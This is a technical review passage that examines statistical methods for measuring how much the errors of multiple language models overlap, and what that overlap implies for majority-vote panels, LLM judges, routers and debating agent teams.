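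Hirsch and colleagues labelled 390 packages by hand, 65 for each possible number of yes votes from zero to five. They could have estimated the correlation between errors by weighting each group by its share of all packages. Instead, they used the vote-based correlation, which was about one half, to argue that adding models beyond three to five would bring little benefit. That argument depends on the correlation between errors, which may have been much lower.

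### Three models that nearly always recommend buying

Zhang did use errors, scoring a call to buy or sell a stock as right if the price moved in the recommended direction over roughly the next month of trading. The count of 1.03 reported earlier comes from applying the standard formula, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96), to 177 calls.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is based on very few disagreements. Zhang sorted 161 of these calls by whether the market had recently fallen. All three models recommended buying in 155 of them and selling in three, so they disagreed in only three. When models give the same recommendation, they are either all right or all wrong, so their errors are identical. The count of 1.03 fairly describes a panel that almost always recommends buying, but it doesn't show whether the models would reason alike about a stock they had doubts about.

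The way Zhang selected calls probably also raised the correlation. Zhang compared the models only on days when all three made a call about the same stock, and did not count a recommendation to hold as a call. This excluded days when one model recommended selling and another recommended holding. Only 189 occasions qualified, although Claude alone made 1,109 calls. Of DeepSeek's 746 calls, 27% were to sell, but almost none of those sell calls fell on the shared occasions.

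The 177 calls are also far from independent. Two calls on the same stock on consecutive days depend on almost the same month of prices, and most of the 24 stocks were in technology and likely to rise and fall together. A bootstrap that resampled calls individually would give too narrow an interval. Resampling whole blocks of dates, as Zhang did when estimating investment returns, would be safer.

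### When the answer key is wrong

Every step of the estimator depends on the answer key, and mistakes in the key can push the count either way. Suppose nine members err independently on 10% of a set of yes/no items, and the key is wrong on 5% of the items, independently of the members' errors. On those items, most members answer correctly and are all scored as wrong together. Measured phi rises from 0 to 0.25 and the count falls from nine to three, although the members still err independently.

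Mistakes that the key shares with the panel raise the count instead. In the earlier common-failure panel, all nine members are wrong on the same 10% of items and err independently on the rest, and the count is 2.9. If the key comes from a similar model and is wrong on those items too, it marks all nine members right on them. The count then rises to 7.4 because the calculation no longer includes the errors that mattered most. To avoid this problem, Kohli used the original RewardBench instead of its successor, some of whose answers come from models in the same families as the judges.

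*RoPoLL* (2026) may show the effect of using a model's labels as the answer key. It reports a mean correlation among thirteen judges of 0.49 on two datasets with human reference labels and 0.71 on a third with labels from GPT-4, and attributes the higher figure to the GPT-4 labels. That explanation can only be right if the correlations are between the judges' errors, because reference labels don't affect the correlation between two judges' scores. If the correlations are between scores, the difference must have another source, such as the material being judged.

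Kohli's answer key has a different weakness, because some of the questions may have no single right answer. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong on MNLI, 36 were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. In 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the key's label. This disagreement isn't enough to explain the low count, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the count was 2.67, which is higher than 2.18 but still far from nine.

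Li and colleagues compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of the 100 annotators choosing it, which avoids assuming a single right answer. Their 32 judges came about as close to the annotators' shares as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. This differs from measuring overlapping errors because it also penalises a panel whose members are all certain where people are divided.

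### Members of unequal accuracy

Unequal error rates limit how high phi can be, but this had little effect on Kohli's panel. Even for the most and least accurate judges on MNLI, the highest possible phi is 0.84. But if one member errs on 5% of items and another on 40%, phi can't exceed 0.28. The pair's count would then be at least 1.56, even if the weaker member repeated all of the stronger member's errors.

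Adding a useless judge can also raise the count. Suppose a tenth judge joined Kohli's panel and guessed at random among the three labels. Its errors would be uncorrelated with the other judges' errors, so the mean phi would fall to 0.31 and the count would rise from 2.18 to 2.62. The count would rise because the panel's average error would vary less from item to item, even though it would be larger overall. Unequal variances would not explain the rise, because a judge that is wrong two thirds of the time has the same error variance as one that is wrong a third of the time. Reporting each judge's accuracy next to the count would reveal the problem.

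### Which models happen to be on the panel

Kohli's interval of 2.07 to 2.31 shows how much the count might change with a different sample of similar items. As Kohli notes, it doesn't cover the choice of judges, which can make a larger difference. Panels of five drawn from the same nine judges had an average count of 1.96, but the best panel reached 2.17, almost as high as the full panel's count.

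Li and colleagues applied the same estimator to 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets. The counts were 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly lower than for Kohli's nine judges even though there were more than three times as many judges. These counts imply mean phis of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, and nine judges with these correlations would count as only 1.8, 2.0 and 1.8. The MNLI figure of 1.8 is well outside Kohli's interval. A different group of 32 models judged online comments for toxicity, and their count was 1.68.

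The two studies differ in more than the age of their models, so comparing them doesn't show that newer models share more errors. The larger panel includes five models from OpenAI and four each from Alibaba, Google, Moonshot and Zhipu. More accurate models also tend to overlap more in their mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

Choosing members for their individual accuracy can make their errors overlap more. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and allowed at most two substitutions. They found substitutions that increased an eigenvalue-based count of independent judgements by 25% to 56% and also made the majority vote slightly more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between fifteenth and last. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains could be smaller on new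 items.

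## Separating shared difficulty from shared flaws

Two models with nothing in common still fail together more often than they would by chance, because some items are harder than others. Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. For critical systems, they had several teams write the same program separately and used the majority output, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that working separately isn't enough to make the programs fail independently.

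They described each input by θ, the share of all potential programmers whose program would fail on it. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². The rate of joint failure across all inputs is therefore the mean of θ². If failures were independent, the rate would be the square of the mean of θ. The first rate exceeds the second by the variance of θ, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

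For example, suppose each program fails on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on 0.01% of them, and a majority of three fails on 0.03%. But if 2% of the inputs are hard enough that half of all programmers get each one wrong, and nobody gets the others wrong, two programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs. A majority of three then fails on 1%, no better than a single program.

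*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to teams that use different methods, and shows that using different methods makes simultaneous failures rarer. Simultaneous failure then depends on whether the inputs that are hard under one method are also hard under another. Difficulty therefore depends on the method as well as the input, which complicates attempts to subtract it.

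### Two uses for the same overlap

Predicting how often a panel's majority will be right requires counting all the overlap in errors that comes from question difficulty, as the trick questions showed earlier. Anyone testing whether two models have a common origin, such as the same training data, has to remove that overlap, because unrelated models would show it too.

The effect of shared difficulty is hard to remove. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 models on Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates of quantities. The models' average errors on each item correlated at 0.83 across pairs. A few items with extreme answers inflated that figure, but measures less sensitive to them still gave 0.60 to 0.69 after correction for a trend linked to the size of the answer. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated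 than others, which is evidence against ancestry as the main cause. Similar training text, the way the items were written and mistakes in the answer key could each produce such correlations. An audit found possible mistakes in only 5.5% of the key, and dropping those items changed little, but the other two explanations remain possible.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

One response is to look only at items that both models get wrong, which removes the effect of how often they fail together. Kim and colleagues did this on two leaderboards, in a study that covered more than 350 models overall. The 60% agreement reported earlier, against a chance figure of one third, comes from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. On the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, most questions have nine wrong options, so the chance figure is 12.7%. The models' wrong answers there matched 42.3% of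 the time, and every pair was above the chance figure.

On Helm, how often two models agreed depended more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. In Kim and colleagues' regression, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by 2.2 percentage points. Agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average than when both had average accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the two effects were closer, at 6.6 and 5.0 points.

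The chance figures assume that a model with the wrong answer picks among the wrong options at random. Real questions often have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others. If three quarters of all wrong answers to each Helm question went to one option, and the rest were split evenly between the other two, unrelated models would agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time when both were wrong. An average of 60% is therefore weak evidence of common origin, although agreement of 97% or more between particular models is much stronger evidence. Tempting options could also explain part of the accuracy effect, because accurate models may err mostly on questions that have one. Where the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same right answer and be marked wrong.

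In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) account for tempting wrong answers. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match by chance. Their score is the share of questions, out of those at least one of the pair gets wrong, on which both give the same wrong answer, adjusted for chance. But they calculate the expected rate of joint failure from each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still raise the score.

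### Similarity beyond chance

Simple agreement has a different defect because accurate models often agree just by being right. Error consistency corrects for this. Models A and B in the first section were both right on 58 of 100 items and both wrong on 18, so they matched on 76%. Two independent models that were each 70% accurate would match on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Error consistency is the agreement above chance divided by the largest possible agreement above chance, which is (0.76 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.43. This equals phi here because the two models have the same error rate.

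*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. Error consistency also uses only each model's top choice, so two models that are split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options count as disagreeing, although their probabilities are nearly identical. The paper proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over questions. Expected agreement is the same quantity calculated as if each model gave its average probability to the right option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones.

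With four options and models that put all their probability on one answer, the expected agreement for A and B is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. CAPA would be (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.50 if they chose the same wrong option on all 18 joint errors, and 0.13 if they never did. Error consistency is 0.43 in both cases.

Neither measure corrects for difficulty, because both define independent models as ones whose errors fall on a random subset of the items. In the earlier example, every model errs on 10% of one half of the items and 90% of the other half, with no link between models, yet their error consistency is 0.64.

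Goel and colleagues considered whether question difficulty explains the similarity between models. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More accurate models had higher CAPA, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant explanation for the trend. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of any particular pair's similarity comes from difficulty.

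### Removing difficulty item by item

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, estimate difficulty separately for each question. They tested 18 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each pair of models, a question's difficulty d is the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong, so the pair's own errors don't affect the estimate.

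They next fit a curve for each model that gives its probability of failing at each level of difficulty. If the two models err independently at a given difficulty, the probability that both fail is the product of their two probabilities. The excess is 1 minus this product when both fail, and 0 minus the product otherwise. Finally, they multiply each excess by the item's easiness, 1 − d, and average over all items. Two invented items show the effect:

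| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Other models that fail | 2 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Each model's expected failure rate | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Expected joint failure | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Weight | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Contribution if both fail | +0.87 | +0.02 |
| Contribution otherwise | −0.01 | −0.10 |

The average excess is zero for independent models with or without the weights. Kuai and colleagues add the weights because they consider a joint failure on an easy item better evidence of a shared blind spot, while a success on a hard item may only reflect a capable model.

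A second score measures whether two models choose the same wrong option more often than its popularity would predict. Kuai and colleagues estimate each wrong option's popularity from the other models' errors, adding one imaginary vote to every option so that none has a probability of zero. The expected rate of matches is the sum of the squared probabilities. They subtract this rate from 1 if the pair's wrong answers match and from 0 if the answers differ, then give more weight to items where a match would be surprising.

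Suppose seven other models fail on a question with nine wrong options. If they all choose the same option, the formula gives that option a probability of 8/16, and two wrong answers should coincide 28% of the time. A match then adds 0.91 to the total. If the seven choose seven different options, the expected rate is 12% and a match adds 1.89. Because of the imaginary votes, the formula greatly underestimates how often unrelated models will match when one option attracts nearly every wrong answer. A very tempting option can therefore still raise the score of models that have no link.

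Kuai and colleagues test whether a score is larger than expected by chance by simulating models that err independently at the fitted rates, and they correct for the number of pairs tested. The ten highest joint-failure scores all belong to pairs of Llama and Qwen models. Some pairs from different companies, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, also stand out on the same-wrong-option score.

### Do the scores predict misplaced approval?

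Shared errors matter for judging because a judge that gets a question wrong will tend to approve the same wrong answer from another model. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key. This raised the apparent accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge. More accurate models lost credit for right answers that the judge had missed.

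Kuai and colleagues used GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as judges on a separate set of 1,000 law and business questions. For each judge and each judged model, they calculated the share of approved answers that were correct and measured how far it fell below that judge's overall share. They correlated this shortfall with several measures of dependence between the judge and the model. They repeated the test on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without answer options, for the 14 models still available. The measures of dependence still came from the biology and psychology questions.

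| Measure of dependence | Law and business | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Correlation of errors after removing difficulty | 0.151 | −0.057 |
| Joint failures as a share of all items either fails | 0.428 | 0.275 |
| Excess joint failure, unweighted | 0.289 | 0.032 |
| Excess joint failure, weighted towards easy items | 0.508 | 0.441 |
| Excess choice of the same wrong option | 0.520 | 0.457 |

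The two proposed scores did best on both sets, and their success on mathematics suggests that they measure something that isn't specific to one subject or answer format. Removing difficulty doesn't seem to explain their success. The two measures that remove difficulty without further weighting did poorly, while the simple share of joint failures, which makes no allowance for difficulty, came fairly close on the first set. Most of the improvement in the joint-failure score came from emphasizing easy items.

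The judged model's accuracy could also explain part of the result. A judge might approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If a model is right 80% of the time, 92% of its approved answers are correct, but if it is right 40% of the time, only 67% are. The weaker model shows a shortfall even though the judge treats both alike. Weaker models can also get higher joint-failure scores, because models that rarely err on easy items have few chances to fail on them together. Kuai and colleagues report correlations without holding accuracy fixed. Their significance tests also appear to treat every judge–model pair as independent, although each judge appears in many pairs. Tieman and Markou avoid this problem by resampling whole models.

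Goel and colleagues controlled for the judged model's accuracy and found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 between nine judges' scores for other models and CAPA. So judges seem to favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, even if the figures of 0.508 and 0.520 overstate how much the dependence explains.

Kuai and colleagues also used their dependence scores to weight the three judges' votes. A judge got less weight if its errors overlapped with those of the other judges or of the model it was judging. They set the weights on 500 questions and tested them on another 500, where accuracy rose from 84.7% with a majority vote to 88.2% with the weighted vote. Weighting by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so the dependence scores contributed at most 0.1 of the 3.5 points. If approval requires more than half the total weight, a weighted vote of three judges can differ from a simple majority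 only when one judge holds more than half the weight and so decides alone. The gain may therefore have come mostly from following the best judge.

### When every model shares the flaw

The adjustment fails when all the models are wrong on the same items, which is the case that matters most to a panel. For any pair in the earlier common-failure panel, the other seven members also miss the 10% of items that every model gets wrong, so those items get the maximum difficulty rating and a weight of 1 − 1 = 0. With an accurate difficulty curve for the remaining items, every pair scores about zero, although phi is 0.26 and the variance-based count is 2.9.

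Suppose instead that only two members share the failure, and the other seven err independently on 30% of all items. Phi for those two is still 0.26, but their joint-failure score is now 0.038, which would be the third highest in Kuai and colleagues' results. The method can find flaws that a few models share, provided most of the others don't have them.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same problem in real data. (Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. They applied it to 72 models on Helm and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, then measured how much the models' errors still correlated after accounting for ability and difficulty. Correlations were high, as in earlier studies, when they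 gave every question the same difficulty, but shrank substantially when they let difficulty vary, and some became slightly negative.

That could mean the models had been largely independent all along, but a second experiment shows why it might not. When Jo and colleagues fitted the same method to OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors appeared almost uncorrelated. As they added models from other developers, correlation among the OpenAI models emerged, even though those models' answers had not changed. With only similar models in the set, the method had attributed their shared errors to very hard questions. It detected the correlation only once the set included models that got those questions right. Similarly, 40 random forests, a simpler kind of machine-learning model, appeared uncorrelated in predicting people's incomes until Jo and colleagues added other kinds of model.

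A flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any dependence between models. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of joint errors, there is some hidden property of the items that makes the models independent once it is known. The simplest such property is the full list of which models fail on the item. That list already gives every model's result, so knowing one model's result can't help to predict another's. They saw a milder form of this effect on both leaderboards, where the remaining correlations moved towards zero as they added dimensions of difficulty.

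Jo and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which causes of agreement to treat as expected, testing several choices, and trying to interpret any hidden property that changes the result. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a second dimension split the models into two clusters, which roughly followed developer and model family rather than strengths in different subjects. They therefore declined to treat that dimension as difficulty, and concluded that some of these models share flaws.

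### Difficulty measured on people

Human results can measure difficulty independently of the models. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, collected 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, with official error rates from cohorts of hundreds of thousands of students. They argue that difficulty estimated from the tested models' own responses can't serve as an outside reference, whereas these error rates existed before any model took the exam.

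People and models find different questions hard. The students' error rates explained only 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy when the models answered with little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length, though a straight-line fit may miss part of the relationship. Models with nearly the same total score could also fail on different questions: one failed where students failed, while another solved the hardest questions but missed easier ones. Adjusting for human difficulty would therefore leave most of the variation between these questions in place, and unrelated models that found the same questions hard would still appear to share flaws.

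Kohli's adjustment has this weakness. Sorting items into three levels of human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the accuracy gap between the panel and simulated independent judges, and sorting them into ten explained 13.5%.

Adjusting for human difficulty can also remove too much. If models learn a popular misconception from text that people wrote, people will often get the same items wrong, and the adjustment will remove a flaw that the models share. The two kinds of adjustment therefore don't give reliable upper and lower limits. The votes don't show which adjustment is closer, because an error common to every model looks the same whatever its cause.

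For some decisions, the cause of a shared error matters less than who else could answer the item correctly. Someone choosing only among existing language models can treat an item that all of them get wrong as hard, because replacing one model with another would not help. If a person could check some of the verdicts and would easily spot the mistake, the error on that item should count as a shared flaw.

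## Simultaneous failure and the limits of larger panels

Adding members raises the variance-based count only up to a limit. If the mean error correlation ρ stays constant as the panel grows, the count k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] approaches 1/ρ. Kohli's nine judges had a mean correlation of 0.391 on MNLI, so their limit is 2.56. The nine count as 2.18 independent judges, and fourteen with the same correlation would count as 2.30, or 90% of the limit.

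The mean correlation may change as models join, because new models can be closely or distantly related to the existing ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna extend the formula to panels made up of families. Suppose a panel has G families of equal size, and models' errors correlate at w within a family and at b between families. As the families grow, the count of independent judgements approaches 1/[w/G + b(1 − 1/G)]. With w = 0.6 and b = 0.3, this limit is 1.7 for one family, 2.5 for three and 3.0 for ten. It never passes 1/b, or 3.3, however many families join. For the count to keep growing in proportion to the panel size k, the mean correlation would have to fall at least as fast as 1/k.

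These limits concern the variance of the average error, not how often the pooled verdict is wrong.

### The error floor in a one-factor model

Turkmen and colleagues assume that each member has a hidden score on each item and errs if the score falls below a threshold. The score is √r × U + √(1 − r) × V, where U and V are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. On each item, all members share U, but each has its own V. A low U makes the item hard for all of them. Any two members' scores have correlation r, which is called the hidden correlation.

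Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. (This Φ is unrelated to the error correlation phi.) If every member has accuracy a, the threshold is t = Φ⁻¹(1 − a). We can then derive the error rate of an infinitely large panel in four steps.

1. For a fixed value u of the shared variable, members err independently, each with probability Φ((t − √r u)/√(1 − r)).
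2. With infinitely many members, the share that is wrong equals this probability.
3. The share exceeds one half, which makes the majority wrong, when u is below t/√r.
4. Since U is standard normal, this happens with probability Φ(t/√r).

The error floor is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√r). If yes and no are equally common and errors don't depend on which is correct, no other way of pooling the votes does better than majority voting, because in this model an item that 40% of members get wrong is always more likely than one that 60% get wrong. This result depends on the normal distribution. In the earlier common-failure panel, reversing unanimous verdicts did slightly better than majority voting.

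With an accuracy of 0.7 and a hidden correlation of 0.5, t is −0.524 and the floor is Φ(−0.524/0.707) = Φ(−0.742), or 22.9%. A single member is wrong on 30% of items and a majority of nine on 24.6%, so adding any number of further members would lower the error rate by less than two percentage points. A majority of nine independent members would be wrong on 9.9%.

Phi is usually smaller than the hidden correlation. In this example, two members are both wrong on 15.7% of items, which gives a phi of 0.32. Using 0.32 in the formula instead of 0.5 would give a floor of 17.6%, which is too low. The gap also depends on the error rate. With the same hidden correlation of 0.5, members that err on only 5% of items have a phi of 0.20. To estimate the hidden correlation, Turkmen and colleagues compute the tetrachoric correlation, which is the value of r at which both scores would fall below their thresholds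 as often as both models actually err.

The hidden correlations averaged 0.55 for twelve models answering medical exam questions and 0.90 for models classifying film reviews as positive or negative. At a correlation of 0.90, a panel whose members are each 94% accurate has an error floor of 5.1%, only slightly below the 6% error rate of a single member.

The formula also assumes that all members are equally accurate, but accuracy on the medical questions ranged from about 66% to 83%. A panel whose members were all 75% accurate, with a hidden correlation of 0.55, would have an error floor of 18.2%. The best model alone erred on only 16.9% of the questions, so a floor calculated for typical members does not limit a panel that includes an unusually good one.

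Larger panels can also do worse because the pooling rule becomes harder to learn. Turkmen and colleagues estimated which answer was more often right for every possible pattern of votes. On general-knowledge questions, this rule had an error rate of 14.1% with six selected models and 17.1% with all thirteen. Thirteen yes/no votes can form 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 examples to learn the rule from.

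### When every member is wrong

The one-factor model specifies how often three or more members fail together, which pairwise correlations alone do not determine. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares two panels of three models in which each model is wrong on half of all items. In the first panel, as in the earlier trio whose third model errs exactly when only one of the others does, exactly two members err on three quarters of items and none err on the rest. In the second, exactly one member errs on three quarters of items and all three err on the rest. Every pair is uncorrelated in both panels, so both have a variance-based count of three. The co-failure rate, the share of items on which every member is wrong, is 0% in the first panel and 25% in the second.

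The majority is wrong on 75% of items in the first panel and 25% in the second, even though the first is the one that never fails completely. The co-failure rate limits the accuracy of any rule that chooses among the members' answers, such as a vote or a router (a program that decides which model should handle each question). When every member is wrong, such a rule is wrong too, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the co-failure rate. Only a rule that picks a correct answer whenever any member gives one would reach that ceiling. A rule that writes a new answer, or reverses a unanimous yes/no vote, can in principle exceed it.

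Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers fail together. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to models with a few billion parameters. All 67 answered 330 questions from MATH-500, and all were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, would therefore be right on 94.8%. The best single model was right on 83.6%, which leaves at most 11.2 percentage points to gain on these questions.

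Chen extends this result from the sample to similar questions with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. If the true co-failure rate were 3.0%, a random sample of 330 questions would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 17 or more that all the models get wrong. We can therefore be 97.5% confident that the true rate is at least 3.0%, and that no voting or routing rule would be right on more than 97.0% of such questions. If the best model's accuracy is taken to be exactly 83.6%, the gain over it is at most 13.4 points. If that isn't worth the cost of running several models, a buyer can drop the idea without building a router.

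The certificate can show that there is little to gain, but not that any rule will achieve the gain it leaves open. It also needs an answer key, because counting the questions that every model gets wrong requires grading the answers, even though Chen at one point calls the certificate "labels-free".

### What the pairwise fit misses

Chen also tested whether pairwise correlations would have predicted the 17 failures. On MATH-500, the mean phi was 0.53 and the mean hidden correlation was 0.78. A one-factor model with a hidden correlation of 0.78 predicts that all 67 models will be wrong on 2.1% of questions, or about seven. The observed rate was 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4. Giving each pair of models its own hidden correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. Using phi instead of the hidden correlation would have lowered the prediction to 0.16% and made the observed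 rate appear 32 times as high as predicted. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

The one-factor model always leaves each member some chance of being right, however low U is, so its predicted probability that all members fail shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If there are items that every model gets wrong, the real co-failure rate can't fall below the share of such items, and the one-factor model underestimates it for large panels. A fit to pairs is exact for two members by construction, but the underestimate grows with panel size. For the earlier common-failure panel, a one-factor fit predicts that all nine members will be wrong on 1.6% of items, but the true figure is 10%. Random subsets of Chen's models showed the same pattern, with observed co-failure rising from 1.0 times the prediction for two models to 2.5 times for all 67.

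The evidence for such a gap in real panels is thin, however. On MATH-500, the whole excess amounts to about ten questions. A few mistakes in the answer key, or a few right answers that the grading program didn't recognise, would produce the same excess with no shared flaw in the models. The other tests also rest on few failures:

| Test | Models | Questions | All wrong | 95% interval for the rate |
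|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | below 3% |
| GPQA science, written answers | 18 | 79 | 10 | 6.2–22.0% |

Grading errors are less likely to affect the programming result, because Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader. On those problems, the observed rate was 3.1 times the one-factor prediction, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.2.

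Turkmen and colleagues found no obvious excess of simultaneous errors when they fitted hidden correlations to twelve models' answers to 8,366 yes/no medical items. The fitted model closely reproduced how often any given number of models erred at once. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The gap should be smaller with a panel of twelve than with one of 67, and a model that guesses on a yes/no item is still right half the time.

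Guessing also affects how to interpret the co-failure rate of zero on multiple-choice science questions. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the probability that all would be wrong is less than one in a million, so a question that no model could answer would almost never count as a co-failure. The perfect selector would get credit for finding a lucky guess. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all 18 models tested failed the same ten of 79 questions. The smaller pool of models may explain part of the change. The count also depends on how many of the five language models grading the answers must approve one for it to be correct. It falls to three questions if one approval is enough and rises to 19 if all five must approve.

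Even when a perfect selector would be highly accurate, practical rules may fall far short of it. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of MNLI items, so a selector that always picked a correct judge when there was one would have been right on 94.9%. Majority vote was right on 72.0%. Chen trained a router to choose among 15 models on an easier mix of tests. The router got 90.6% of held-out questions right and the best single model got 90.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5-mini, used as the router and given a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

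Across all 455 possible trios of the 15 models, the majority vote was less accurate than the trio's best member, by an average of 10 points on a harder test and 2 points on the easier mix. The weaker members often outvoted the strong one. When Chen restricted the comparison to models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three samples from the best one. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between samples from the same model.

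### A scaling law for team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna propose a formula for how the effective number grows with the size of a team of N agents, their term for members that may exchange answers. They replace the constant correlation with one that can decline as the team grows, cN^(−β), which gives

effective size = N/[1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)].

The exponent β determines how the effective size changes as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective size levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, it grows without limit but more slowly than the team, roughly as N^β/c. At β = 0.25, for example, doubling a large team increases the effective size by about 19%. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

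They fitted the formula to 44 combinations of model, task and mode of interaction, with teams of up to 30. In all but three, the team consisted of copies of one model, usually a small one. They report R² values of at least 0.97, with a median of 0.999. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so these figures look like near-perfect agreement.

The test is much easier to pass than it looks, because it fits effective size divided by N. If the effective size stays near 1.2, this ratio still falls from about 0.6 for two agents to 0.04 for thirty because N grows. Almost all the variation in the ratio is among the smallest teams. If the formula with c = 0.85 and β = 0 were exactly right for teams of 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20, but the true effective size at thirty were twice what it predicts, R² would still be 0.99.

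Predicting large teams from small ones is a better test. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the formula to teams of two, three and five copies, then used it to predict teams of seven to thirty. The mean error was 5.5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 11.9% for a Llama model and 5.8% for a Mistral model. A general power law and a logistic curve did far worse, but each had three parameters fitted to only three points. The older constant-correlation formula, which has one parameter, had errors of 8.3%, 14.1% and 6.6%, so most of the predictive success comes from that formula and β adds a little.

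Both formulas were off by 27.4% on average for teams that mixed the three models, which are closer to the usual panel. The worked example in the published procedure also doesn't match its formula. With the stated c of 0.57 and β of 0.014, the formula gives ratios of 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31 for teams of two, three and five, but the example lists 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65.

### Why independent samples get a positive correlation

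Bertalanič and Fortuna assign zero correlation to samples that never interact, but their fits for such samples give c = 0.93 on hard exam questions, 0.86 on graduate-level science and 0.43 on arithmetic word problems. The earlier distinction between a fixed item and a whole set of items partly explains this discrepancy.

The fits measure the variety of the team's answers, calculated from entropy, rather than their correlation. This measure treats any two matching answers as redundant, so a thousand people who each answered a yes/no question by flipping a coin would have an effective size of about two, although their answers are independent. With four options the measure can't exceed four, so on multiple-choice questions it must level off once the team is large enough, whatever the models do.

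The correlation between two independent samples doesn't depend on how many others are drawn, but the number of different wrong answers grows with the team. This growth explains why the fit for independent samples on arithmetic has β = 0.25, a value that suggests falling correlation. When Bertalanič and Fortuna used correctness instead of variety for their main model, β was at most 0.013 in all nine combinations of task and interaction, and the effective size levelled off between about 1.1 and 1.6.

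### When agents see each other's answers

Correlation can depend on team size if agents influence one another. In the main experiments, each copy first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it saw the other copies' latest answers. In a control condition called self-correction, it saw its own previous answer presented as if it came from a colleague. The results for thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B were:

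| Task | Condition | Unanimous | Unanimous and wrong | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Debate | 80% | 30% | 57.9% |
| | Self-correction | 69% | 24% | 58.7% |
| Arithmetic | Debate | 47% | 26% | 26.4% |
| | Self-correction | 12% | 3% | 28.2% |
| Graduate science | Debate | 76% | 48% | 31.8% |
| | Self-correction | 57% | 35% | 31.3% |

Debate made the copies agree far more often than self-correction did, but it did not make the team more accurate. On arithmetic, more than half of unanimous answers were wrong after debate, compared with about a quarter after self-correction. Accuracy in both conditions was far above the 10% of a single first attempt, so the benefit came from answering again rather than from reading the other copies' answers. In a third condition, the copies saw answers to unrelated questions, and on arithmetic they were unanimous about as rarely as after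 self-correction.

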